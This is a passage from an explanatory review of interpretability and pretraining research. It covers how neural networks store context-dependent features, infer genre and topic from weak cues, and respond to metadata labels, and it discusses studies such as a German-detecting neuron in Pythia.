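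The remaining 20 are intersection features, which are active only when a pattern occurs in a given context, such as "repetition in a comedy" or "exclamation marks in a tragedy". A comedy feature and a tragedy feature can never be active together, so this is the anti-correlated case again. When james__p trained a network on these features, the network stored all 20 and reached a lower loss than the one trained on the original features.

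Ten dimensions are enough because the network can give each comedy feature its own dimension and store one tragedy feature in the opposite direction along it. In a comedy, the ten numbers in the narrow layer are exactly the ten comedy features, and the tragedy features receive readouts of zero or less, which the ReLU sets to 0. The roles are reversed in a tragedy, so the network makes no errors in either genre.

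james__p calls the two descriptions equivalent "in some sense", and the qualification is necessary. In the original task, the network's output for a tragedy feature in a comedy doesn't affect the loss. In the rewritten task that output has to be 0. Opposite directions meet this extra demand at no cost, so it does little to explain the different results. What matters more is that the rewritten list contains the genre and the original list did not, a difference that james__p also points out. The experimenter supplied the genre by hand, much as Daumé did when he gave a classifier separate copies of each feature.

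The study concludes that models may store intersection features where they can, if they have enough information to work out the context. The experiment supports the claim about storage, but it doesn't show a network constructing intersection features, because the network received them ready-made.

### When the text gives the genre away

The same commenter objected that the toy data leave out the differences between real comedies and real tragedies. In real text, these differences let a person or a model deduce the genre and then concentrate on the features that matter in it. In reply, james__p agreed that the toy examples don't contain enough information to deduce the context.

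If the context depends on x, the proof no longer applies. The expected loss becomes

E[Σᵢ wᵢ(x)(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²], where wᵢ(x) = E[Iᵢ(C) | x]

Here wᵢ(x) is the expected importance of feature i, given the whole text. Because the weight now varies with the input, a network can reduce its loss by confining its errors on a feature to inputs where that feature's weight is small.

The commenter proposed an experiment in which a text is a comedy whenever x₁ is above zero, and tentatively predicted that the same small network would give the same results. The two-feature example allows a rough check. Let the first feature count whenever it is active, and let the second count whenever the first is inactive. The costs are then:

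| Arrangement | Cost | Cost if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | p²/3 | 0.0033 |
| Only the first feature stored | p(1 − p)/3 | 0.030 |
| Opposite directions | p²/6 | 0.0017 |

Opposite directions still give the lowest loss, so the prediction holds for the best arrangement. But using the same direction for both features, previously the worst option, is now a close second. When the first feature is inactive, the shared direction carries only the second, which is the one that matters, so errors now occur only when both features are active.

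If the network had to fit more features into the same space, such a large change in loss could well alter what it stores, though the example doesn't prove that it would. The label is also an extreme case, because whether a feature counts depends on whether that same feature is present. A typical genre cue is weaker evidence, and it tells us about features other than itself.

### Building an intersection feature

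With one more layer, a network can construct intersection features from a genre cue. Let x be a feature between 0 and 1, such as the amount of repetition, and let t be 1 in a tragedy and 0 in a comedy. A single hidden unit computes

ReLU(x − t)

In a comedy this is ReLU(x), which equals x. In a tragedy it is ReLU(x − 1), which is 0 because x is never above 1. The unit therefore represents repetition only in a comedy. A unit that computes ReLU(x − (1 − t)) represents it only in a tragedy. Twenty such units, one for each feature in the genre where it counts, would turn the independent features of the first experiment into the anti-correlated ones of the third, and ten dimensions would then hold them all.

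The subtraction works perfectly only if the network's estimate of the genre is certain. If t is 0.3 for a comedy, a repetition value of 0.6 shrinks to 0.3, and a value of 0.2 disappears. If t is 0.7 for a tragedy, a value of 0.9 is reduced only to 0.2, when it should be removed. A network could reduce these errors by pushing t closer to 0 or 1 before the subtraction, but it would still lose the features that matter in any text whose genre it misclassified.

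Training may not produce a unit that does this, even though such a unit is possible. james__p suggested training a toy network with additional layers to see whether it learns the conversion by itself, and expected the input would need to include a feature for the label.

### Tasks where the input names the relevant bits

Another artificial task includes the context in the input and makes the answer depend on it. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, call it multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of zeros and ones in two parts:

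1. The control bits name the subtask. Exactly one of them is 1.
2. The task bits are random. For each subtask, a fixed small set of them is relevant.

The answer is the parity of the relevant bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. In one example, the second control bit is on, which makes task bits 2 and 7 relevant, and the network has to ignore the other task bits.

Their main experiments had 500 subtasks and 100 task bits, with three relevant bits per subtask, so a given task bit matters in only about 15 subtasks on average. Even there, it carries no information about the answer without the other two relevant bits. With comedies and tragedies, a network could ignore the genre and still rebuild most features, but a network that ignored the control bits here would have to give the same answer to inputs that need different ones.

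Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, at different points for different subtasks. The average loss fell smoothly because it combined many separate drops. Networks with more neurons or more training data solved more subtasks, roughly from most to least common. The most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest, as calculated from their formula.

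These results show that even a small network can learn from the input which features matter, and that when capacity is short, rare contexts are the first to receive none. The abrupt drops in loss would fit a network that learns a separate mechanism for each subtask, such as units that respond to certain bits only when a particular control bit is on. But the experiments tracked the loss and did not identify such units, so they are only indirect evidence for intersection features.

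A text can belong to several contexts at once, as a review of a jazz album does. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) extends the task in a similar way by allowing several control bits to be on at once, with no task bit relevant to more than one subtask. The answer is then the parity of all the relevant bits. If each subtask has three relevant bits, turning on two control bits makes six bits relevant. A network would not need a separate mechanism for every combination of contexts, because it can compute the parity of six bits from the parities of the two groups of three, but genres and topics may not combine this simply.

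### Words from real text

Words in real texts are correlated in far more complicated ways than two groups of ten features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks of Elhage and colleagues' design on real text. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common words such as prepositions. Each of the roughly 1.6 million training examples covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded only which of the 10,000 words appeared in them. The networks had to compress each example into a few hundred numbers and then reconstruct it, and the loss weighted every word equally.

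Prieto and colleagues found that interference can help, whereas in the toy experiments it was mostly something to avoid or filter out. If "December" and "Christmas" often appear together and the network stores them in similar directions, "December" adds to the readout of "Christmas" when both are present. They call this constructive interference. "Christmas" alone produced a readout of only about 0.2 instead of the correct 1, and words such as "December" and "Day" brought it closer to 1.

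How well the network rebuilt "Beatles" depended even more on the other words in the input. The network hardly rebuilt it when it was the only word, but in real passages the network accounted for over half of the variation in whether "Beatles" was present. It rebuilt "Beatles" better in context than alone in 81% of the held-out passages that contained the word. The figure was also 81% for "Christmas", and it was 100% for "mbar", a unit of air pressure that appears with words like "barometric".

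Relying on companions could cause false alarms, because a passage may contain a word's companions without the word itself. A negative bias prevents most of these false alarms. For example, related words raise the readout of "Beatles", but usually not enough to make it positive. The disadvantage is that the readout is too low when a word appears in an unusual context.

Context here changes how much each word contributes to one prediction, the third sense of importance, but not its importance in the loss. "Beatles" has little effect alone but helps to produce a clear readout when it appears among related words. How the network stores a word depends on which other words accompany it. This agrees with the toy experiments, where changing which features occurred together altered what the network stored, but changing which ones counted did not. The contexts here are topics, since encyclopedia articles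 are all of one genre. Each example also covers a long stretch of text, so a word has many chances to appear with the words that usually accompany it.

The number of dimensions in a network affects whether it uses interference or filters it out. In a test with 12 artificial features, correlated in a cycle like the months of the year, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, with neighbours reinforcing each other. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in opposite pairs, and those with 12 gave each feature its own dimension. On the Wikipedia data, words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker ones when it had 800. The clusters returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain that filtering requires a direction of about unit length for every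 word, while constructive interference works with much smaller weights overall.

Both mechanisms can occur in one network. With 800 dimensions, a decoder without a ReLU could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, and another 4,073 needed the ReLU. The remaining 5,405 words are in neither group, presumably because the network rebuilt most of them poorly. A poorly rebuilt word can still lie near related words, so a sensible-looking cluster doesn't show that the network stored every word in it accurately.

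Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are far simpler than language models and that they cannot fully explain when each mechanism dominates. But they found similar clusters on a second collection of web text and in a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) say it is an open question whether networks counteract interference or use it.

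Stevinson and colleagues also show how a model can fail when features occur in combinations absent from the training data. They searched for small changes to the input that would make a simple classifier give the wrong answer. The changes they found closely matched the ones predicted from the overlaps between feature directions, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0 for random changes. Storing comedy and tragedy features in opposite directions creates the same kind of weakness for texts that mix the two genres.

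## Can a model tell the genre or topic from the words?

The toy networks given "comedies" and "tragedies" could not adapt to the genre because nothing in their input indicated it. Ordinary text contains many cues to its genre, most of them weak. A model that combines these cues can identify the genre with near certainty, even though no single word is conclusive.

### Averaging over genres

One can write any next-word probability as an average over genres:

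P(next word | text) = Σ_g P(next word | text, g) × P(g | text)

The first factor is the word's probability if the genre is g. The second is the probability of that genre given the text so far, and Bayes' rule gives its value. For two genres, the odds are

P(comedy | text) / P(tragedy | text) = [P(comedy) / P(tragedy)] × [P(text | comedy) / P(text | tragedy)]

Suppose that comedies and tragedies are equally common, and that a text contains several cues, each 1.5 times as likely in a comedy. If the cues are independent of one another within each genre, each one multiplies the odds of comedy by 1.5. Suppose also that a certain word has a 2% chance of coming next in a comedy and a 0.2% chance in a tragedy. (All the figures in this example are illustrations, not experimental results.)

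| Comedy cues seen | Odds of comedy | Probability of comedy | Probability of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.10% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.28% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.88 | 1.79% |
| 9 | 38 | 0.975 | 1.95% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.983 | 1.97% |

The first cue raises the probability of comedy by 0.10, and the tenth raises it by less than 0.01. Word scores based on deleting one word at a time would therefore be close to zero for all ten cues, even though removing all ten returns the probability to 0.5. The cues are equally informative, since each adds log 1.5, or about 0.41, to the log odds. Their effects on the probability differ only because it cannot rise above 1.

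"Removing" a cue here means hiding whether it occurred, because a cue's visible absence is also evidence. Suppose each cue occurs in 30% of comedies and 20% of tragedies. Seeing that a cue is absent then multiplies the odds of comedy by 0.7/0.8, so a text that visibly lacks all ten is a comedy with probability 0.21, not 0.5.

Real cues are rarely independent. If the ten cues came in five pairs that always occurred together, the second cue in each pair would add no information, and the correct probability would be 0.88. A model that treated all ten as independent would overestimate it at 0.98.

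### Why next-word training rewards the inference

A language model's loss on each word is the negative log of the probability it gave that word. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, which depend on the genre. In the example, a model that ignores genre always gives the word a probability of 1.10%. A model that infers the genre gives it 1.97% after ten comedy cues, which lowers its loss by 0.84 bits each time the word occurs there. Training can therefore teach a model to infer genres without genre labels.

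Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this idea to explain how language models pick up a task from a few examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word, although nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples. On their account, it learned to do this from ordinary documents such as short biographies, which tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To continue such a document well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is.

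In their mathematical version, every training document has a hidden "concept", which determines how likely each kind of item is to follow another. A concept is more abstract than a genre, but it has the same role in the formula. The model's prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by the probability of each concept given the prompt. After n examples, the weight of a rival concept θ relative to the true concept θ* is proportional to

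exp(n × rₙ), where rₙ = (1/n) log [ P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*) ]

If rₙ approaches a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially, leaving only the true concept. In the comedy example, each cue contributes −0.41, so after ten cues the odds of tragedy are exp(−4.1), or about 0.017.

A list of examples is an unnatural document. A biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps make the prompt improbable even under the right concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still infers the right concept if each example provides more evidence against every other concept than the jumps could obscure. Longer examples help because each token adds evidence, while the amount the jumps could obscure is fixed for each example.

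The proof assumes a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly. To test real networks, the researchers built a small artificial data set with hidden concepts. Two kinds of network trained on it learned from examples in the prompt, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. This ability depended on the training data containing those concepts. Larger networks also learned better from the prompt even when their training loss was no lower, which the theory does not cover.

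### Decoding topics from activations

These results concern a model's predictions, which it could in principle make without representing the topic or genre in its activations. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) looked for such a representation directly.

They start from de Finetti's theorem, which applies to sequences whose probability does not depend on the order of their items. For such a sequence,

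P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁ … xₙ) = ∫ P(xₙ₊₁ | θ) P(θ | x₁ … xₙ) dθ

where θ is the hidden process that generated the items. Predicting the next item well is then equivalent to inferring θ. Sentences obviously depend on word order, but a document's topic depends on it much less, so Zhang and colleagues expected language models to infer topics. Many of the genre cues that Kessler and colleagues counted, such as question marks and terms of address, also keep their value when the order changes, so the argument should extend to genre.

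Their definition of a topic comes from a standard statistical model called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), in which a topic is a list of probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. It generates a document as follows:

1. Draw a mixture of topics, such as 70% weather and 30% geography.
2. For each word, pick a topic at random according to the mixture.
3. Pick the word at random according to that topic's list.

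For the first experiment, they used this recipe to generate 10,000 documents of 100 words each, with five topics and 1,000 different words. They trained a small transformer to predict the next word and froze it. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict each document's true topic mixture from the transformer's activations. The probe's accuracy is how often it identified the document's main topic. The setting α controls how evenly the documents mix topics, and higher values make the task harder.

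| α | Next-word transformer | BERT | Learned word vectors | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 83.6% | 85.8% | 87.0% |
| 0.8 | 75.5% | 51.5% | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| 1.0 | 70.5% | 46.6% | 79.4% | 79.6% |

BERT is a model that learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The LDA column shows an approximate upper limit, because LDA assumes the same process that generated the data.

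The baseline in the column for learned word vectors comes close to the ceiling without a language model, using only one vector per word, learned together with the probe. A probe could therefore succeed on a transformer that had only passed on the identity of each word. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues generated five data sets from five different sets of topics, trained a transformer on each, and tried to decode the topics of every data set from every transformer. If the transformers only passed on the words, a newly trained probe should do equally well on all five data sets. Instead, each transformer gave high accuracy only on the data set it was trained on. The contrast was weaker for BERT.

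They then turned to real text and to existing models, including three sizes of GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 2. Nobody knows the true topic mixture of a real document, so the probes had to reproduce the mixture that LDA estimated, with either 20 or 100 topics. The best trained models scored about 30 to 41 percentage points higher than an untrained GPT-2:

| Text | Topics | Best language model | Untrained GPT-2 |
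|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 62.9% | 27.3% |
| Newsgroup posts | 100 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Wikipedia articles | 20 | 88.5% | 58.1% |
| Wikipedia articles | 100 | 74.2% | 32.9% |

On the newsgroup posts, which cover 20 topics, random guessing would score 5%. An untrained network scores far above that because even random weights preserve some information about the input words. Model size made little difference. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, scored 61.4%, and Llama 2, with 7 billion, scored 62.6%.

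The probes also did better at points in a newsgroup post where the model predicted the next word better. This held after the researchers controlled for position in the document and the document's overall predictability. This would be expected if predicting words and inferring the topic go together, but both could also improve for a third reason, such as an unusually informative passage.

### Reading genre from activations

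In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) applied probes to genre. They used Mistral-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and two collections of text.

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues built the first collection by writing 669 prompts for varied kinds of writing and giving them to a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 Turbo divided the answers into 3,914 chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labelled each as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. People then reviewed the labels and removed mistakes, which presumably explains why the published counts for the five categories add up to only 3,238. The second collection was the Corpus of Online Registers of English, which Rönnqvist and colleagues had used to find keywords. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues merged its finer categories into eight, including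 news report, opinion, personal blog and sports report.

They ran each text through Mistral-7B, averaged the activations over its tokens at each layer, and trained a range of standard classifiers on 80% of the texts. They measured performance with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories equally, however rare each category is. The best classifiers reached 0.98 on the generated chunks and 0.71 on the web texts. Deeper layers generally gave better results. The trained network consistently did better than a copy with random parameters.

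The control supports the claim that training made genre easier to read from the network. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues go further and take it as evidence that the probes read true representations and do not exploit spurious correlations. But a trained network also encodes topics more clearly than a random one, as the newsgroup results show, and some of these categories are partly topics, so a probe could recognise a sports report by its subject alone. The 0.98 score also comes from an easy task, because code looks very different from speech and the prompts were meant to produce distinct kinds of text. Both scores are the best among many combinations of classifier and layer, which somewhat inflates them.

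Surface words already carry much of this information. Rönnqvist and colleagues' linear classifier had an average F1 of 65% on the same corpus, but with different categories, so the figures are not directly comparable. The probes show that genre is easy to recover from a language model's activations, but not whether the model uses the inferred genre.

### How well people recognise genres

A model can't be certain of a genre when the text is ambiguous, so human judgements are a useful reference point. For *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024), Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues hired 12 people to label 9,124 English sentences from 11 genres, such as fiction, interview, textbook and vlog. They also labelled the same material as 1,796 five-sentence passages. Three people judged each item, and nobody saw a sentence both alone and in its passage.

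| | Single sentence | Five sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on genre | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Majority vote matches the source | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| Agreement on 10 topics | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Agreement on 100 topics | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The agreement figures are Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The correct genre was defined as the type of source the text came from, and the annotators did not know that a correct answer existed.

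Surrounding text helped most with spoken genres. Conversations, interviews and vlogs differ in whom the speaker addresses, which is hard to see in a single remark. Academic papers, biographies and textbooks were hard to tell apart even with five sentences.

Some of the errors were reasonable. All three annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it came from a work of fiction. A line of dialogue in a novel reads like conversation, so a good reader who sees only that line should give conversation a high probability. The annotators also labelled a sentence about great poetry being born out of failure as textbook, but it came from an interview. They seemed to recognise when the evidence was weak, since the majority vote was wrong more often on the sentences they marked as unsure.

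For topic, by contrast, more context did not raise agreement between annotators, and lowered it when there were 100 topics. Barrett and colleagues attribute this to the label "no topic". Annotators often agreed that a single sentence had no topic. When they saw five sentences, they chose actual topics, which were more informative labels, but their choices were more spread out, so they agreed less often.

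DeBERTa, a language model trained on the source labels, identified the genre of 73.2% of single sentences and 89.5% of passages in a separate test set. It did better than the annotators' majority vote, but it had learned from thousands of labelled examples what each genre means in this collection, while the annotators had only descriptions. Both did better on passages than on single sentences, as the comedy example leads us to expect of any reader who combines weak cues.

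### Stating the source during training

Developers can supply the genre, rather than leave the model to infer it, by putting a label such as the source or topic at the start of each training document. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes doing this with content type, language, domain and source, on the grounds that such labels make the next token easier to predict. This leaves open how the model will later handle text without a label.

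Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this on artificial text for which they knew every hidden choice. They generated each string with a grammar that has five levels:

1. Start with a single symbol.
2. Replace it with two or three new symbols, following one of the rules for the first level.
3. Replace each of those symbols in the same way, and continue until the string has passed through all five levels.

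Each level has two sets of rules, one of which is chosen at random for each string. This gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The label is the list of five choices, such as (0, 1, 1, 0, 1). It corresponds to a genre because it restricts the form of the text without fixing the content.

The researchers trained transformers on strings, half of which began with labels and half with blank placeholders. The labels gave the first one, three or all five choices, depending on the model. Another model always received blanks. Errors on the labels did not count towards the loss. The researchers then tested all the models without labels.

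Average next-token loss was practically the same for every model, but the models differed when they had to complete a string. The table gives the share of completed strings that the grammar rules allow, by the number of tokens in the prompt:

| Choices given in training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
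| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Probes of the models' activations showed a matching pattern. After five tokens, the probes did no better than chance at recovering the hidden choices from the models trained with labels for three or five of them, but they could recover some of that information from the model trained without labels. After 50 or 100 tokens, the difference had largely disappeared.

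Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction in two. Let x be the prompt, y the continuation and j the label:

P(y | x) = Σⱼ P(y | x, j) × P(j | x)

A model trained with labels learns to predict the content from a known label, but has less need to learn to infer the label from the prompt. It cannot infer the label from a short prompt, so it cannot use what it knows about the content each label implies. When the prompt is long enough to make the label easy to infer, the model's better knowledge of the content improves its predictions.

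The comedy example can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a model trained with labels knows that the word has a 2% chance in comedies and 0.2% in tragedies, but can't infer the genre from five cues. A model trained without labels infers the genre correctly but has learned blurrier estimates of 1.6% and 0.6%. For a comedy, the correct probability is close to 2% (these numbers are invented for the illustration):

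| | Trained with labels | Trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| After five cues | 1.10% | 1.48% |
| After ten cues, when both models infer the genre | 1.97% | 1.58% |

The explanation is plausible, but it does not easily account for one result. If models trained with labels infer the grammar badly from short prompts, their next-token predictions should be worse there. Yet the loss at the fifth position was 0.8867 for the model trained without labels and between 0.8866 and 0.8867 for the others. The researchers suggest that the gain in one factor offsets the loss in the other, but this would have to happen almost exactly at every position they checked. Perhaps the models' probabilities were nearly the same, and small differences decided which continuation they produced. This fits one result for single-token prompts, where the average score was 20% with a spread of 40 points. One success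 in five runs would give those figures if all completions within a run succeeded or failed together.

The completion test does not directly check whether the model chose the right grammar, because it accepts any string that the combined rules allow, even one that switches between rule sets partway through. The gains on long prompts are only a few points, and giving all five choices did not clearly help. The evidence that labels can weaken the inference from short texts is therefore stronger than the evidence for why this happens.

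### Source labels on web pages

Real labels are less tidy than the choices in a grammar. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They put a label before 90% of the documents and left it empty for the rest. The label was the page's web address, a score for educational quality, or a topic and a format chosen from 24 of each. They then averaged accuracy over nine standard tests, such as science and common-sense questions, without giving any label:

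| Label in training | No worked examples in the prompt | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Web address | 46.9% | 47.8% |
| Quality score | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Topic and format | 46.3% | 46.7% |

Only the web address helped, and only when the prompt was longer. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Fan and colleagues regard this as confirming the result from artificial grammars. The two results are consistent, but worked examples also show the model what kind of answer to give, so the prompt's length may not be the reason. They could not reproduce the gains of MeCo, an earlier method that switches to unlabelled text for the last 10% of training. It scored the same as ordinary training.

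Topic and format labels did prove useful for steering what a model writes. When the researchers supplied a suitable label at test time, the model trained on topics and formats rose from 46.7% to 47.5% on the same nine tests. They could also exaggerate the label's effect by choosing each word w according to

P(w | text) × [ P(w | text, label) / P(w | text) ]^γ

At γ = 0 the label has no effect, and at γ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction for a text with that label. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals P(label | text, w) / P(label | text), which measures how much the word w would raise the probability of the label. (The paper does not include this derivation.) A γ above 1 therefore gives extra weight to words that are cues for the label. With the topic set to fashion and beauty, the format to a personal blog and γ to 4, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated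 because "he wore too much jewelry".

Web addresses may have worked better because they are more specific. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), replaced the whole-number quality score with a two-digit one, and the 24 topics and formats with free descriptions by a language model. Both finer labels raised the five-example average to 47.3%, while the coarse versions stayed near 46.7%. The reason may be that, as in the comedy example, a model can usually infer a broad topic or format after a few sentences. A label that states it then adds little to the rest of the document, while a more specific label stays informative for longer.

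The site name in a web address usually indicates the page's format and quality, and the rest usually indicates its topic. Training with the site name alone gave 47.2%, the rest alone 46.9%, and the whole address 47.7%. Addresses also lowered the training loss faster, but this was partly because the model could copy words from the address into its predictions for the page, so a lower loss with labels does not by itself show that a model has learned more about genre or topic.

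The follow-up also used probes and found that the model trained without labels was the worst at encoding a document's topic, quality and author. This conflicts less than it appears to with the results from the artificial grammars. The follow-up's probes used activations after up to 100 tokens, a length at which the differences between Higuchi and colleagues' models had largely disappeared. Labels may therefore weaken inference from the first few words but strengthen it over a longer passage.

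In principle, putting the label at the end of a document avoids the trade-off, because the model then has to predict the label from the text, which trains P(j | x) directly. When Fan and colleagues did this with the detailed topic and format descriptions, the average was again 47.3%, and the model matched ordinary training with 20% fewer tokens. With the two-digit quality scores, the average was only 46.8%. The model predicted those scores very accurately, and the researchers suspect that it specialised in that task at the expense of others. All these gains are about one percentage point or less, and the models were far smaller than current commercial ones.

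Most of these experiments test models without labels, so they don't separate the effect of training with labels from the effect of seeing one during testing. *MAPLE* (2026) separates the two by training ten models of 500 million parameters on news articles. Half of the models are trained with the web address, country and continent stated at the start of each article, and all ten are tested both with and without that information. The data, network design and training procedure are otherwise the same. Because all the texts are news, the comparison covers where an article comes from, not its genre, but the same method would work for genre labels.

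## Does the model use the genre to reinterpret words, or predict from the genre itself?

Probes can detect a text's genre from a language model's activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses the genre. A model can use the genre to reinterpret a word, changing what the word contributes to the answer, or to predict directly, making an answer more or less likely whatever the word contributes.

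Suppose a model judges whether a writer liked a concert, and "sick" is praise in forum posts but a complaint in newspaper reviews. Let g be 1 for a forum post and 0 for a newspaper review, and let w be 1 if the text contains "sick". The model's log odds of a favourable verdict are

f = a·g + c·w + d·g·w

The number a measures direct prediction, and d measures reinterpretation. "Sick" contributes c in a newspaper review and c + d in a forum post. The table sets c to −1 (the figures are invented):

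| Model | Newspaper, no "sick" | Newspaper, "sick" | Forum, no "sick" | Forum, "sick" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction (a = 2, d = 0) | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reinterpretation (a = 0, d = 3) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both (a = 2, d = 3) | 0 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

All three models classify texts containing "sick" as unfavourable to the concert in newspapers and favourable in forum posts. But the model in the top row doesn't reinterpret the word. It shifts its prediction towards favourable for any forum post, and towards unfavourable whenever "sick" appears, regardless of genre. An analyst who looked only at texts containing "sick" could therefore wrongly conclude that this model had learned the slang.

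The comparison has to use log odds because converting them to probabilities can create an apparent interaction, as in the "good but slow" example, and that interaction would look like reinterpretation.

### A neuron for German text

The best-understood context feature involves language rather than genre. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons in Pythia-70M that distinguish German from English. They recorded each neuron's activation on European Parliament text, 10,000 times in German and 10,000 times in English. They then fitted a threshold to 16,000 of these values and tested it on the other 4,000. At some point in training, 229 neurons identified German with an F1 score of at least 0.85.

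To find out which of them the model used, Quirke and colleagues silenced each neuron by fixing it at its average value on English text. For most of the 229, this had no noticeable effect on the model's loss in either language. A neuron can therefore identify the context accurately and contribute almost nothing. (They silenced the neurons one at a time, so some may have had backups, and many were accurate only briefly during training.)

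One neuron in layer 3 was different. Silencing it in the trained model raised the loss on German text by more than 10%. They then separated the effect that goes straight to the output from the effect that passes through later layers:

1. Run the model normally and record the activations of the later layers.
2. Silence the neuron but hold the later layers at their recorded values. The rise in loss is the neuron's direct effect.
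3. Silence the neuron, let the later layers respond and record their new activations.
4. Restore the neuron but give the later layers the activations from step 3. The rise in loss is the indirect effect.

The German neuron's direct and indirect effects were both large. The direct effect is prediction from the genre itself, since the neuron's output weights strongly promote frequent German tokens and do almost nothing for frequent English ones. The indirect effect is closer to reinterpretation. Neurons in later layers respond to short sequences of tokens that are common in German and promote the token that comes next, but they activate only if the German neuron is active. The same word fragment therefore affects the prediction mainly in German text. These later neurons behave much like the intersection features that were supplied by hand in the toy networks, but the model learned them in training.

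Quirke and colleagues measured the indirect effect on 189 three-token sequences. They checked each one by placing it after 20 random tokens drawn from the 100 most frequent in German, which confirmed that the model could complete the sequence without the rest of the sentence. Silencing the neuron more than doubled the loss on these sequences. But they had picked sequences that depended strongly on the neuron, so the increase is not a good estimate for German sequences in general.

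### How the German circuit formed

Pythia's developers saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training, so researchers can see when each part appeared. Around checkpoint 10, the model learned both to detect German and to complete the German sequences. The neuron's F1 score had reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13, yet silencing it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%. Completing the sequences hardly depended on the neuron before checkpoint 30, and the dependence then grew slowly over the rest of training.

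For a while, then, the model could recognise the context and complete the sequences, but it didn't use the context to complete them. A probe would have decoded the language easily throughout this period.

The model's loss on the sequences did not fall noticeably as the connection formed, so it is unclear why it formed. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the connection reduces interference. A model has to store many rare sequences, so it probably stores them in superposition, and unrelated text will then partly activate some of them. Requiring the German neuron to be active would filter out these false activations. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the toy experiments, in which features that could never be active together were the easiest to store in a small space.

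The slow growth also complicates the account of Michaud and colleagues, in which a model acquires its abilities in many separate, sudden steps. Quirke and colleagues do not claim to have refuted this account, but they note that even the sudden step at checkpoint 10 may be a side effect of gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training.

### Slang and literal uses of the same word

A forum post and a news report can use the same word in different senses. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, collected 8,621 examples of words that have both a literal and a slang sense. "Fire", for instance, is literal in a sentence about London burning and slang in "That movie was straight fire". The examples covered 130 terms in English, 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian. The label for each example's sense either already existed or came from the language model GPT-4o-mini.

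They ran the sentences through Gemma-2-9B-IT and used sparse autoencoders with 131,072 features to examine two of its layers. For each feature i they calculated

Δᵢ = P(i active | slang) − P(i active | literal)

counting only activity on the target word itself. In layer 20, the highest-scoring feature for English was active on 60% of slang tokens and 8% of literal ones. For Hebrew the figures were 24% and 3%, and for Russian 29% and 1%.

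Ten features in layer 20 ranked among the top 100 in all three languages. When Kialy and colleagues shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the three lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than seven. The scores pool all the terms in a language, so a feature that only responded to one word could score well if that word were usually slang. This is a particular risk in Hebrew, where five words supply 79% of the slang examples. The overlap matters because a feature that responded to one word would be less likely to rank highly in all three languages.

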